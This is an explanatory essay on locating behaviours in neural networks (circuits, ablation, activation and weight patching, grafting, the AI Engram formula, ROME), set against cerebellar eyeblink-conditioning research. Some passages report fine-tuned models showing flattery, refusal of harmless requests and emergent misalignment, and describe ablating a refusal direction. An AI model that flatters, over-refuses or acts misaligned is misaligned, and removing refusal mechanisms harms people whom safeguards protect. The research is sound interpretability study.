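A circuit is a set of components in a language model that together produce a behaviour. The 2022 study of name copying in GPT-2 Small judged its circuit by three criteria, which *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) restates. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the full model's behaviour by itself. It is complete if it contains every relevant weight, and minimal if it contains only relevant weights. A weight is relevant if changing it would affect the behaviour after at least one possible ablation of the rest of the model.

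In the example, A and B form a faithful circuit but not a complete one, because C matters once A is removed. The circuit of A, B and C is complete. It is also minimal by Chang and Bergen's definition, because all three components are relevant, even though the circuit would still work if any one were removed. A researcher who calls a circuit minimal may therefore mean that it has no redundant components, or only that it has no irrelevant ones. The backup name movers in GPT-2 Small are redundant but relevant, so a complete circuit has to include them.

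Checking completeness would mean trying every possible ablation, which is rarely feasible, so Chang and Bergen recommend testing necessity and sufficiency instead. They say the sufficiency test should start from an empty network, or from a small one that researchers already understand, because other parts of the full model may produce much of the behaviour.

To provide such a starting point, they looked for the weights that let a model guess the next word from the current word alone (bigram prediction). They froze the model and trained a mask that gives each weight a number, which ends up near 1 (keep the weight) or 0 (set it to zero). The training favoured masks that made the model match real bigram frequencies and penalised them for every weight they kept.

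In Pythia 1B, a model with about a billion weights, keeping only 0.17 per cent of the weights outside the tables that convert words to and from numbers was enough to produce word probabilities that closely followed bigram probabilities (a correlation of 0.959 on a logarithmic scale). Removing those same weights from the full model made it repeat a single common word, whereas removing equally many random weights from the same parts of the model did almost nothing.

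Chang and Bergen describe the weights as necessary and sufficient for basic next-word prediction, but the two tests again concern different behaviours. The weights are sufficient for bigram prediction and necessary for the model's ordinary, much better prediction. The set's size also depends on how close a match the researcher wants. The 0.17 per cent amounts to 1.4 million weights, but the correlation keeps improving until about 10 million. The penalty keeps the set small but does not guarantee that every remaining weight is needed.

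In a control experiment, Chang and Bergen gave Pythia 1B's layers random weights, kept its trained word tables and searched again with no penalty on size. They found a subset with a correlation of 0.986, almost the same as in the trained model (0.987). Choosing which weights to keep is evidently a form of training, and it can produce a behaviour that the network's layers never learned. The damage from removing the chosen weights is therefore better evidence that the trained model relies on them. Chang and Bergen say that other weights might do the same job, so the set may be neither complete nor unique.

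In 2024, Shi and colleagues turned similar criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. The circuits that researchers wrote into a model by hand met the criteria, while those found in trained models met them to varying degrees.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether a network's behaviour has only one explanation, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate. They trained the networks on simple logical functions and found several circuits that each reproduced the same network's behaviour without error. One circuit could also have several valid interpretations.

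They had the same problem when they started from an algorithm and looked for directions in the network's activity that could represent the algorithm's intermediate steps. Several algorithms fitted one network perfectly, and a single algorithm fitted several sets of directions. Simple logical functions have few possible inputs, so many mechanisms can produce the same outputs for all of them. Testing on a wider range of inputs might rule out some of these mechanisms.

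*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) extends the question to pretrained language models from three families as they answered ordinary questions. The experimenters tested every subset of small groups of neurons, of the kind that researchers report as circuits, to see how much of a group the model needs and whether separate parts of it can each do the job. In one experiment, the results of zero ablation and resample ablation disagreed completely for the same neurons. Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale explains how this can happen. Experimenters who claim to have found a minimal set therefore have to state how they switched the other components off.

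### The walking circuit of a simulated fly

In the most detailed recent study of minimal sets, Pugliese and colleagues (2025) simulated 4,604 neurons in the nerve cord of an adult fruit fly, using part of a map of nearly all the fly's neurons and connections. They then removed neurons until only 148 remained, which together could still produce a walking rhythm.

Mahdavi and colleagues tested whether this circuit is minimal. In every test they kept the stimulated neuron and the 144 motor neurons whose output is measured, because a search could otherwise succeed by removing the neurons that define the task. That left only three neurons in question, numbered 277, 617 and 1167 in the simulation.

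They ran the circuit with 32 new sets of values for the simulation's uncertain parameters and scored how rhythmically the motor neurons fired, from 0 to 1. The 148-neuron circuit scored an average of 0.017 lower than the full simulation, within the limit of 0.05, and produced the rhythm every time. Without the three extra neurons, it scored 0.912 lower and never produced the rhythm. Removing any one of the three was just as damaging, as was replacing one with its counterpart on the other side of the body.

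None of the trio's neurons can be removed, so it is a minimal set. Mahdavi and colleagues also call it size-minimal, but only among subsets of the published circuit. They tested very few of the roughly 14.8 billion possible trios in the simulation.

Whether the trio is unique depends on the limit. Mahdavi and colleagues ran their own search from seven random starting points. Three runs ended with the published trio, two ended with neuron 86 in place of 1167, and two stopped at much larger sets. On the 32 new parameter sets, the trio with neuron 86 lost 0.078. The published trio is therefore the only minimal solution they found with a limit of 0.05, but there are at least three sets of similar size with a limit of 0.10.

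Neuron 86 is not necessary for the rhythm, but adding it to the published trio reduced the worst loss on any parameter set from 0.332 to 0.004. An experimenter who stopped at the minimal set would miss a neuron that makes the rhythm much more dependable.

In the five successful runs, the search needed only 66 to 97 tests to reach 148 neurons. It removes large groups at once and splits a group only if the removal fails, which works well when very few neurons matter. It works less well when units can replace one another, as A, B and C can, because removing either of two groups may succeed even though removing both fails. In small artificial systems of this kind, three quarters of the combined removals failed, and the search had to go back to removing the groups one by one.

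Mahdavi and colleagues also report that the necessary neurons depend on the task. For the original rhythm, their search kept ten neurons besides the fixed 145. When it only had to make enough individual motor neurons oscillate, it kept four, three of which were among the ten. This is weak evidence about what each task needs, because the ten include 277, 617 and 86, and those three were enough for the original rhythm under the same limit in another run. The search had probably stopped before reaching a minimal set.

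Two larger claims depend on what the fixed neurons can do alone. In another simulation of the nerve cord, Mahdavi and colleagues could delete every neuron except those they stimulated and the motor neurons, and still keep 95 per cent of the response, so a tiny sufficient set means little there. In a simulation of the fly's whole central nervous system, with 176,422 neurons, the 18,752 fixed neurons failed every time, and adding 93 others made them pass. But the limit for passing was loose, and the response was still 46 per cent worse than in the intact simulation. Language models need the same comparison. Pythia 1B's word tables reach a bigram correlation of 0.628 with none of the weights in its layers, so Chang and Bergen's subset accounts only for the rise from there to 0.959.

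All these results describe simulations, and Mahdavi and colleagues do not claim that a living fly walks with three such neurons. Pugliese and colleagues had already found the trio with the same simulation and score, so finding it again checks the search but adds no independent evidence about flies. Mahdavi and colleagues call a set "certified" when its averages and failure rates meet statistical limits on new parameter values, which is not a proof. With only 32 sets of parameter values, a bound that made no assumptions about how the losses are distributed would be too wide to certify the trio.

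### Networks trained with few connections

In an ordinary network, most units connect to most units in the next layer, which gives training many overlapping ways to produce the same behaviour. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained language models with most weights forced to zero. They pruned these models and ordinary ones to the smallest circuits they could find for a set of simple tasks. Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. Pruning tested whether a circuit was sufficient for a task. To test whether a sparse circuit was also necessary for that task, they ablated it and left the rest of the model intact, which severely impaired performance.

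The result also shows that the size of a circuit depends on the particular network. Two models can predict text equally well even though one uses sixteen times as many parts as the other for a simple task. Gao and colleagues try to connect sparse and ordinary models by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with linear maps that convert each model's activity into the other's.

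*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people could individually interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in an ordinary model used for comparison. But the same weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each, so deleting even a small circuit could damage other behaviours that use the same weights.

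### One direction or a hundred neurons

The size of the responsible part also depends on what counts as a part. Suppose that 100 neurons each have an activity of 1 when a model recognises a dangerous request and 0 otherwise, and that the model refuses if their activities add up to at least 40. Any 40 of these neurons are sufficient, which gives more than 10²⁸ minimal sets. No single neuron is necessary, and an experimenter has to silence 61 of them to stop the refusals. If each neuron counts as a part, the behaviour is widely spread and highly redundant.

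If the components are instead directions in activation space, the same network has only one component responsible for refusal. That component is the direction in which all 100 neurons rise together. It is sufficient on its own to produce refusal, and removing it stops every refusal.

Finding a single direction that controls a behaviour sometimes means little, because whenever a later step depends on a weighted sum of a layer's activations, the weights define a direction that controls that step. At the last layer, whether a model scores "Sure" above "Sorry" depends on such a sum, whatever the model has learned and wherever it learned it. The finding is more informative in an earlier layer, where one direction may not be enough, and when a direction identified on some prompts also works on very different ones. The toxic persona in GPT-4o met this standard only in part, because no single direction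 reproduced all the effects of fine-tuning.

### Cerebellar cortex or interpositus nucleus

Krupa and colleagues silenced 2 per cent of the cerebellum, including both the interpositus and the cortex above it, so it is also unclear whether the rabbit's memory lies in one or both of them.

Freeman describes a standard model in which learning requires changes in both the cerebellar cortex and the interpositus nucleus. In the cortex, granule cell axons come to excite Purkinje cells less strongly, so the Purkinje cells inhibit the nucleus less when the tone sounds. In the nucleus, the mossy fibres that carry the tone signal come to excite interpositus cells more strongly.

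Picrotoxin provides some of the best evidence for a change in the nucleus. The drug blocks the receptors through which Purkinje cells inhibit interpositus cells, so injecting it into the nucleus largely cuts the nucleus off from the cortex. Trained rabbits given the injection still respond to the tone, but much too early. If only the cortex had changed during training, the response should have disappeared. *Memory Consolidation in the Cerebellar Cortex* recounts that these early responses become more frequent over training at the same rate as normal learned blinks, and decline in much the same way when the experimenter changes the pitch of the tone. A general rise in the excitability of the nucleus would not explain this sensitivity to pitch, so stronger mossy-fibre connections are the likelier cause.

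The experiment also suggests that good timing depends on the cortex. The change in the nucleus may be sufficient if the behaviour is defined as any learned response to the tone, but the animal seems to need the cortex too if the blink must cover the eye when the puff arrives. However, when experimenters also blocked the excitatory input to the nucleus, the early responses vanished, but some animals then made small blinks at the right time. Unless the picrotoxin had left some of the cortex's influence intact, these blinks must have come partly from outside the cerebellum.

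Christopher Yeo's group reached a different conclusion about storage by using a drug to silence cells after each day's training. Of the four rabbits in which the drug fully silenced both the cortex and the nucleus, three made no learned blinks over the first four sessions, while control rabbits were responding on more than 90 per cent of trials by the fourth. Seven rabbits in which the drug had worked only in the nucleus learned normally. This difference supports consolidation in the cortex. It also counts against the idea that the cortex forms the memory and passes it to the nucleus within a few hours of training, because the drug would have blocked this transfer in the nucleus-only rabbits too.

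Some of the memory survived, however. Without the drug, the four rabbits needed about three training sessions to reach the level control rabbits reached in four, a savings of about 25 per cent. With so few animals, the difference was not statistically significant. *Memory Consolidation in the Cerebellar Cortex* offers several explanations, including incomplete silencing, storage in the cortex on the other side and a smaller change in the nucleus. It also says the experiment does not rule out storage outside the cortex.

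More direct evidence of a change in the nucleus comes from mice. Broersen, Albergaria and colleagues (2023), in *Synaptic mechanisms for associative learning in the cerebellar nuclei*, compared 11 trained mice with 13 that had received the same signals and puffs at random intervals. The trained mice had more mossy-fibre endings in the interpositus. In smaller groups, the trained mice also had more inhibitory synapses there, nearly all of them from Purkinje cells, but not more climbing-fibre endings.

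The extra mossy-fibre endings appeared on both sides of the cerebellum, although the puff hit only one eye. Trained mice also moved other parts of the body when the signal came, so some of the new endings may serve those movements. Counting the endings cannot show whether the learned blink depends on them.

Broersen and colleagues also used light to activate mossy-fibre endings in the interpositus in place of the tone. Mice learned to blink at this signal with good timing, and adjusted their timing when the puff came later. Silencing granule cells, the usual route into the cortex, did not impair this learning but did impair learning from an ordinary visual signal. So the nucleus can apparently support well-timed learning with little help from granule cells, though mice normally need them to learn from a real signal.

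Before this work, Mogensen, Bengtsson and Jörntell (2016) pointed out in *No Medium-Term Spinocerebellar Input Plasticity in Deep Cerebellar Nuclear Neurons In Vivo?* that the evidence for changes at these mossy-fibre synapses came from slices of juvenile brain. Nobody had directly shown such changes in a living adult. Broersen and colleagues narrowed that gap by finding more connections after training, though they did not follow individual synapses as they grew stronger.

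Gornov, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *Purkinje cells in eyeblink conditioning*, reviewed 74 animal studies. Wherever experimenters recorded from Purkinje cells in lobule HVI of the cortex that received the puff signal, the cells learned to pause their firing at about the right moment for a blink. But the pause could be the stored memory or reflect a change earlier in the pathway. Telling which would require altering the cells and recording from them in the same study, which only three of the 74 did. Most of the others either altered Purkinje cells, usually genetically in mice, or recorded from them, most often in ferrets.

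## Copying, comparing, transplanting and editing: tests no animal allows

Neuroscientists have seldom altered Purkinje cells and recorded from them in the same study. In a neural network, an experimenter can alter any component, record all the others during the same run, then restore the original weights before the next test. The experimenter can also copy a trained network, list every weight that training changed, and move some of those weights into the version from before training. Thompson's laboratory could do none of this with a rabbit, and these tests might have ended several of its disputes sooner.

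### Exact copies as controls

Experimenters cannot compare a rabbit that has a lesion with an identical rabbit that has none. They can compare it with other rabbits, but those differ in anatomy and in how well they learned. They can also compare it with its own earlier performance, but it has since aged, recovered from surgery and perhaps trained further. A surgeon also cannot make the same lesion twice. The dispute over lobule HVI lasted partly because nobody could be sure that two laboratories had removed the same tissue.

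An experimenter can ablate a component in one copy of a network, leave another copy intact and give both the same inputs. If both copies also use the same random numbers to choose words, any difference in their answers comes from the ablation. Another laboratory can repeat the ablation exactly.

All copies of a network count as one subject. An ablation that abolishes refusal in one copy will abolish it in a thousand, but that is no evidence about a network that started from different random weights. The rabbit experimenters automatically got some evidence of whether their results held across individuals, because every rabbit was different. Network experimenters have to repeat the test on separately trained networks, and the results often change. For instance, the single neurons that Yona and colleagues found for people and places worked much less consistently outside the Qwen family.

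### Which of the changed weights matter

Broersen and colleagues had to compare trained mice with other mice to find out whether training adds mossy-fibre endings in the interpositus. Developers of a network can save checkpoints, which are copies of all its weights at chosen moments in training. Subtracting one checkpoint from another gives every change in the weights between those moments. But ordinary fine-tuning changes a very large number of weights throughout the network, so the experimenter still has to find out which changes produce the behaviour.

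A small change to a weight can affect a network's output more than a large one. Suppose an output is the sum of two inputs, 100 and 0.1, each multiplied by its own weight. Training raises the first weight by 0.01 and the second by 1. The first change adds 100 × 0.01 = 1 to the output and the second adds 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the first has ten times the effect even though it is a hundred times smaller.

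The effects of changes in different layers may not add up. If a signal of size 1 passes through two links of strength 1 and training raises both to 2, the output rises from 1 to 4. Either change alone would have raised it only to 2. Of the total gain of 3, each link accounts for 1 by itself, and the remaining 1 depends on both, so no list of changes can divide it between them.

### Complete recordings and probes

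Thompson's group could miss cells between its recording sites, and laboratories that recorded from different parts of the interpositus disagreed about its role. An experimenter can record every activation in a network, which avoids this sampling error, but testing so many units risks false positives. If 100,000 units have nothing to do with a behaviour, about 1,000 of them will still pass a statistical test with a false positive rate of 1 in 100, so the experimenter has to confirm any finding on new inputs.

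Researchers often search these recordings with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact about the input from the network's activity. A probe might learn to tell from one layer's activity whether a request is dangerous. If it succeeds, the layer contains that information, but the network may not use it. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 3 for dangerous requests and 1 for safe ones, but every weight leading out of the neuron is zero. The probe will be right every time, even though changing the neuron cannot affect the network's answer.

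Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare decoding information from a network's activity to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. They follow an account on which a pattern of activity represents something only if it carries information about it, affects the task in a suitable way and can be wrong. An experimenter could test the last two conditions by imposing the pattern for danger while the model reads a harmless request. If the pattern represents danger, the model should treat the request as dangerous.

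A probe on the rabbit's hippocampus would have predicted the learned blink very well, even though the blink does not depend on the hippocampus. Failing to decode something is also weak evidence that it is absent. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes patterns of activity that make a model perform a task even though a standard method of translating activity into words does not reveal the task.

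### Patching between the models before and after fine-tuning

An experimenter who has a copy of the model from before fine-tuning can give both versions the same input and patch activity from one into the other. Any effect must then come from what fine-tuning changed.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues used this method in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) to study why training on arithmetic made a language model better at a different task. The model reads which object is in each of seven boxes and then has to name the object in one of them. Llama-7B was right 66 per cent of the time, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82 per cent.

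In the original model, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads that could do the task as well as the whole model. Some heads find the position of the right object in the text, others pass this position on, and a last group uses it to retrieve the object. With the other heads ablated, the same 72 heads reached 73 and 72 per cent in the fine-tuned models. Most of the mechanism therefore existed before fine-tuning, although the full improvement also depended on other heads.

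They then copied the heads' outputs from the fine-tuned models into the original, one group at a time. Copying from the fetching heads alone raised the original to the fine-tuned models' accuracy, and copying from the heads that pass on the position also helped a great deal. But the fetching heads come last in the circuit, so their outputs include the effects of any earlier improvement. The experiment shows where the improvement is present, just as recordings from the red nucleus showed where the learned signal was present. It does not identify the weights that produced the improvement. The same limitation applies to *Alignment is Localized* (2025), which reports swapping a whole layer's activity between a base model and a version trained on human preferences.

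Later experiments have narrowed the question to which words of the text carry the change. A language model does not reread the whole prompt for every word it writes. It keeps a store of numbers for each earlier position, called the KV cache, which its attention heads consult. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, let one model read the prompt and another write the answer from the first model's cache. They fine-tuned three models, with up to 8 billion weights, on 12 behaviours and swapped the caches in both directions:

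| Original model with fine-tuned cache | Fine-tuned model with original cache | Behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the behaviour | Mostly loses it | Answering in German, refusing harmless requests, writing in lower case, flattery, emergent misalignment |
| Shows the behaviour | Keeps it | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
| Does not show it | Loses it | Misalignment in Qwen, if the swap leaves out the last position of the prompt |
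| Does not show it | Mostly keeps it | Extracting data, analysing sentences, converting spelling to pronunciation |

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice made 7.2 per cent of one Qwen model's answers misaligned. The original model gave no misaligned answers by itself, but 4.8 per cent of its answers were misaligned when it used the fine-tuned model's cache throughout. For habits and dispositions, much of the effect came from a few positions, especially the system prompt and the fixed markers around the user's message, which were the same in every training example. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning acts like learned steering at these positions, activating behaviour the original model could already produce.

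These results locate a behaviour at positions in the text, not in particular weights, because a model uses the same weights at every position. They may also depend on how the model was trained. Loos and Eberle mainly used a form of fine-tuning that restricts changes to simple patterns within each weight table. When they changed all the weights freely or took larger training steps, the fine-tuned models seemed to rely less on their own caches.

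Combining two models can also create behaviour that neither has. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports swapping activity between models and their fine-tuned versions as they processed textbook summaries. In one case, activity from the fine-tuned model lowered the original's score to −0.48, although the fine-tuned model scored −0.04. An experimenter who checked only the direction of the effect would have counted this as a successful transfer, so the result must also match the fine-tuned model's in size.

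In OLMo 2, another model from the same experiments, swapping activity at the positions of the text never transferred the difference. Swapping it at the positions after the text transferred the difference from layer 12 onwards. The original model's score fell from −0.12 to −0.50, equal to the fine-tuned model's. Fine-tuning had apparently changed what the model did with its representation of the text, and a probe on the text alone could have missed this.

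### Grafting changed weights into the original model

Copying weights tests where a behaviour is stored more directly than copying activity does. In a two-layer network where fine-tuning changed only the first layer, copying the second layer's activity into the original network transfers the new behaviour. Copying that layer's weights has no effect because they are the same in both networks, so the first layer's weights must be copied instead. The equivalent test in rabbits would be to transplant a few strengthened synapses into an untrained rabbit and see whether it blinked at the tone.

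Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, called this operation grafting. The grafted weights are

*W*(grafted) = *W*₀ + *m* × (*W*₁ − *W*₀)

where *m* is 1 for each weight that takes its fine-tuned value and 0 for each that keeps its original one. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an early language model, on 13 tasks such as telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Then they ran a short search for a mask that kept performance high while transferring as few weights as possible. Fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01 per cent, were enough to recover at least 95 per cent of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. At that size, transferring the weights that had changed most worked much less well.

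The 95 per cent is a share of total accuracy, some of which a model could get by guessing. When the task was to decide whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy fell from 88.0 to 84.7 per cent, and guessing gives 50. The graft therefore kept 34.7 of the 38 points above chance, or 91 per cent, which is still a lot for so few weights. Searching for the mask is itself a kind of training, so a useful control would be to search for an equally good graft among the changes from an unrelated task. Panigrahi and colleagues provide related evidence from models that learned several tasks together. Grafts for different tasks hardly overlapped, and each worked mainly for its own task and similar ones.

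Whether a small graft exists also depends on the training program. Panigrahi and colleagues obtained these results with a simple program. With AdamW, a widely used alternative, they found no small graft that worked well unless they added a penalty on how far the weights moved. The two programs produced models with similar accuracy, so two networks can perform a task about equally well even when only one of them has a compact store.

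In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) taught four language models, by fine-tuning, invented facts about which actors had appeared together in films. During each test, the model used its fine-tuned weights at some positions in the sentence and its original weights at the others. The models recovered nearly all the learned performance when they used the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last word before the answer, and almost none when they used them everywhere except those two places.

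For some models and sentences, one of the two places was enough. The model could either attach the new fact to the actor's name as it read the name or look the fact up just before answering. Nief and colleagues also fine-tuned a control model on sentences of the same form that did not contain the tested facts. A savings test needs this kind of control for general learning. At the last word, the changes to attention could come from the control model, but the changes to the blocks of neurons in the final layers had to come from a model that had learned the facts.

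In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared moving weights with moving activity. They used pairs of Llama models, an original and a version trained to follow instructions. For each instruction, such as writing only in capital letters, they found a direction in activation space that distinguishes prompts with the instruction from prompts without it. Then they copied one component's activity or weights from the trained model into the original and measured how much of the difference along that direction this restored.

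Moving activity picked out mainly attention heads in the middle layers, whereas moving weights picked out neurons in earlier layers. Ablating a few of the attention heads badly damaged performance, but restoring those heads alone in the original model recovered little of it. The early neurons did better on both tests. One would expect this pattern if the heads relay a signal that the neurons help to create, much as the red nucleus relays a signal from the interpositus.

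The evidence is strongest for the capital-letters task. Sun and colleagues studied only six kinds of instruction, because the others did not yield a direction that steered the model reliably. Testing every neuron exactly would take an estimated 20 days for a model with 13 billion weights. An approximation took 28 seconds but agreed with the exact method on only about half of the thousand highest-ranking neurons.

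Grafts also need a control for position, since a large enough one might work anywhere. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) describes one such control, in which experimenters copied a block of layers from a model trained to reason into a matching model trained to follow instructions, then moved the block along the network two layers at a time.

### AI Engram: calculating a memory trace from the weights

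Grafting requires a copy from before training and a search for the right weights. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, propose a formula that needs only the finished network and examples of what it has learned. They start from four criteria used in research on animal memory. For a network that sorts pictures into ten classes, the part of the weights that holds the concept "cat", written *W*⁺, should meet these requirements:

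| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Specificity | *W*⁺ has no effect on pictures of anything else |
| Reactivation | *W*⁺ reproduces the activity that cats normally cause inside the network |
| Sufficiency | Adding *W*⁺ to a naive network lets it recognise cats |
| Necessity | Subtracting *W*⁺ from the trained network removes this ability and spares the other nine classes |

The calculation treats each layer separately. Let the columns of *X*⁺ be the inputs that the layer receives when the network sees cats (the targets), and let the columns of *X*⁻ be its inputs for the other classes (the references). If Δ*W* is the change that training made to the layer, the criteria amount to making this sum as small as possible:

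‖(*W*⁺ − Δ*W*)*X*⁺‖² + ‖*W*⁺*X*⁻‖²

The part before the plus sign is small when *W*⁺ affects the targets in the same way as the whole learned change. The part after it is small when *W*⁺ hardly affects the references. Kwon and colleagues then assume that the weights started at zero, so that Δ*W* is simply *W*. The solution is

*W*⁺ = *W*Σ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

Here Σ⁺ is *X*⁺ multiplied by its transpose, which measures how strongly each pair of inputs is active together across the targets, and Σ⁻ is the same for the references. The symbol † stands for the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse when one exists and the nearest substitute otherwise. The whole expression after *W* is a filter that keeps input patterns that occur only in the targets, removes those that occur only in the references and partly keeps those that occur in both.

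A layer with two inputs and one output is enough to see how this works. Let *W* = [2, 3], so that the target input (1, 1) gives 2 + 3 = 5. If the only reference is (1, 0), then

Σ⁺ = [[1, 1], [1, 1]], Σ⁻ = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and Σ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)† = [[0, 1], [0, 1]]

where each inner bracket is a row. This gives *W*⁺ = [0, 5], and subtracting it leaves [2, −2]. The target's output falls to 0, while the reference still gives 2, so the removal is perfect. If (0, 1) is a reference as well, Σ⁻ becomes [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and *W*⁺ becomes [5/3, 5/3], which leaves [1/3, 4/3]:

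| Weights | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, [2, 3] | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| After removal, reference (1, 0) only | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| After removal, both references | 5/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 |

With both references, the formula removes only two thirds of the target's output and changes the outputs for both references. Removing more would change those outputs further, because the target is the sum of the two references, so any edit that leaves both of their outputs unchanged must leave the target's unchanged too. With a single reference, the output for (0, 1) falls from 3 to −2, because the formula does not protect inputs that are not listed as references.

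The result also depends on how many examples the experimenter collects. If each of the two references appears ten times, *W*⁺ shrinks to [5/12, 5/12] and removes only a sixth of the target's output, although the network and the concept are the same. Kwon and colleagues partly compensate by multiplying *W*⁺ by an adjustable strength before subtracting it.

### How well the removal works

In a network that sorts pictures into ten classes, removing one class's engram sharply reduced accuracy on that class and left the other nine largely intact. The method also worked with 100 classes, where removing one class lowered accuracy on closely related ones by an average of 0.80 percentage points and hardly affected the rest.

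The experimenters could also check whether removal left the network as if it had never learned the target class, by training another network from scratch without that class. They scored how closely the two networks' accuracies matched, with 1 as a perfect match. On the ten-class task, the method scored 0.984 at its best strength, compared with 0.956 for the best competing method and 0.999 for two networks that had both trained without the class. At the standard strength of 1, it scored 0.930, below the 0.952 achieved by training the network further on the other nine classes, so its advantage depended on tuning the strength.

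They also tested a Llama model of about a billion weights, which had learned facts about invented people. On a scale where 0 matches a model that never saw the facts and 1 matches the model that learned them, word-for-word recall fell to 0.028, compared with 0.095 for the best competing method that trains the model to forget. But the overall score, which also covers general ability and privacy, was lower, at 0.818 against 0.955 for the best competitor. Most of the shortfall was in privacy, which measures how hard it is to tell that the model once trained on the facts. The privacy score was 0.645, against the competitor's 0.955.

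Some sign of the earlier training therefore remained, and a savings test on the same facts could measure how much. The method's clearest advantage is speed, since it took about two minutes and required no further training.

### Why W⁺ may not be an engram

Kwon and colleagues built the four criteria into the formula, so meeting them inside a layer is not independent evidence of a memory. The formula will return a *W*⁺ for "cat" even from a network with random weights that cannot recognise cats. Within each layer, that *W*⁺ will still reproduce the effect of cat pictures and avoid affecting other pictures as far as the inputs allow. The formula does not guarantee how the whole network will respond to new pictures after the removal, so the good results on that test are the real evidence.

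The reported experiments mainly support necessity. When the starting weights are zero, adding *W*⁺ to the start and subtracting it from the finished network impose the same equation on the targets, so the algebra no longer separates sufficiency from necessity. An independent test of sufficiency would be to put the engram for "cat" into a naive network and check whether the network could then recognise cats. The experiments instead remove, strengthen or weaken engrams in trained networks. In a network that reconstructs photographs of faces, for example, these changes could add or remove glasses and beards.

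The assumption that the weights started at zero is a more serious problem for the name, because Semon's engram is a lasting change, and a change has to be measured from a starting point. Suppose the layer in the example had weights [2, 1] before training, so that the target already gave 3, and training changed them by [0, 2]. With the single reference (1, 0), putting this actual change into the formula gives *W*⁺ = [0, 2], and subtracting it restores the earlier output of 3. Assuming the weights started at zero gives *W*⁺ = [0, 5] instead, and subtracting that reduces the output to 0, lower than it was before training. This would be like removing a rabbit's whole response to the tone, including its hearing, to remove the learned blink.

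Kwon and colleagues tried using the real change from fine-tuning in the Llama model. The overall score fell from 0.818 to 0.446, and word-for-word recall rose from 0.028 to 0.617. Their explanation is that editing one layer changes what the next layer receives, so a correct calculation would have to treat the layers in sequence and would lose the method's speed. They accept that the method identifies a part of the finished network that serves a function and does not reconstruct what training changed. By that description, *W*⁺ is closer to a precisely targeted lesion than to a memory trace.

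It also gives little information about where the behaviour is stored. The calculation runs over every layer and gives patterns spread across whole weight tables, not a short list of units. The Llama results narrow this down somewhat. Editing only three kinds of weight table, two that determine where attention heads attend and one that controls how strongly neurons respond, worked as well as editing everything (both scored 0.819 overall). Editing all the other tables scored 0.238. However, these three kinds of table occur in all 16 layers. This is like finding that a memory depends on one type of synapse throughout the brain, which is useful but not the kind of answer Thompson was looking for.

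### Whether a successful edit reveals location

The AI Engram formula closely resembles earlier formulas for editing what a model knows. Those formulas give the target a new output, and the AI Engram formula sets that output to zero. Successful editing with either does not show that the edited weights held the knowledge. In the chain of three links from tone to blink, for example, an editor could halve the blink by halving any one link, even if training had changed only the middle one.

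Researchers have argued about this mainly in the case of facts. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a method for locating a fact, and ROME, a method for changing it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes how both work. In causal tracing, a model completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", giving "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The experimenter adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. The experimenter then copies the activity at one position and a few neighbouring layers from the clean run into the noisy one. If the probability of "Seattle" rises, that activity carried information about the fact.

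ROME changes a single table of weights in one block of neurons. It treats the table as a list of associations between a pattern for the subject and information about it, and adds the smallest suitable change that makes the old pattern produce new information. In its simplest form, with weights *W*, subject pattern *k* and desired output *v*, the rule is

new *W* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

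where *k*ᵀ is *k* written as a row. With *W* = [2, 3], *k* = (1, 1) and *v* = 9, the rule adds [2, 2] and the output for *k* rises from 5 to 9. ROME also uses statistics about other subjects to limit the damage to them. Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit from the average results of causal tracing, which pointed to early and middle layers.

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing a particular fact predicts where ROME can best change it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, could state correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside the layers that researchers usually edit, but editing the usual layers still worked. At layer 6, the standard choice, facts with a stronger trace were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The layer ROME edited explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success,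 and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

These percentages need careful reading because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent in every layer tested except the last. Much of the variation therefore probably came from the contrast between that layer and the others, which left little for tracing to explain. But if editing works almost anywhere, its success at one layer cannot show that the fact was stored there. When Hase and colleagues designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, tracing did predict success to some extent, but the choice of layer still mattered much more.

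Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem in earlier work on truthfulness. Researchers had used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, and steering those heads made its answers more truthful. Steering 16 random heads in the same way had much less effect. This control is weaker than it looks, because the steering directions came from the same activity as the probes and so were likely to work best in the heads where the probes worked best.

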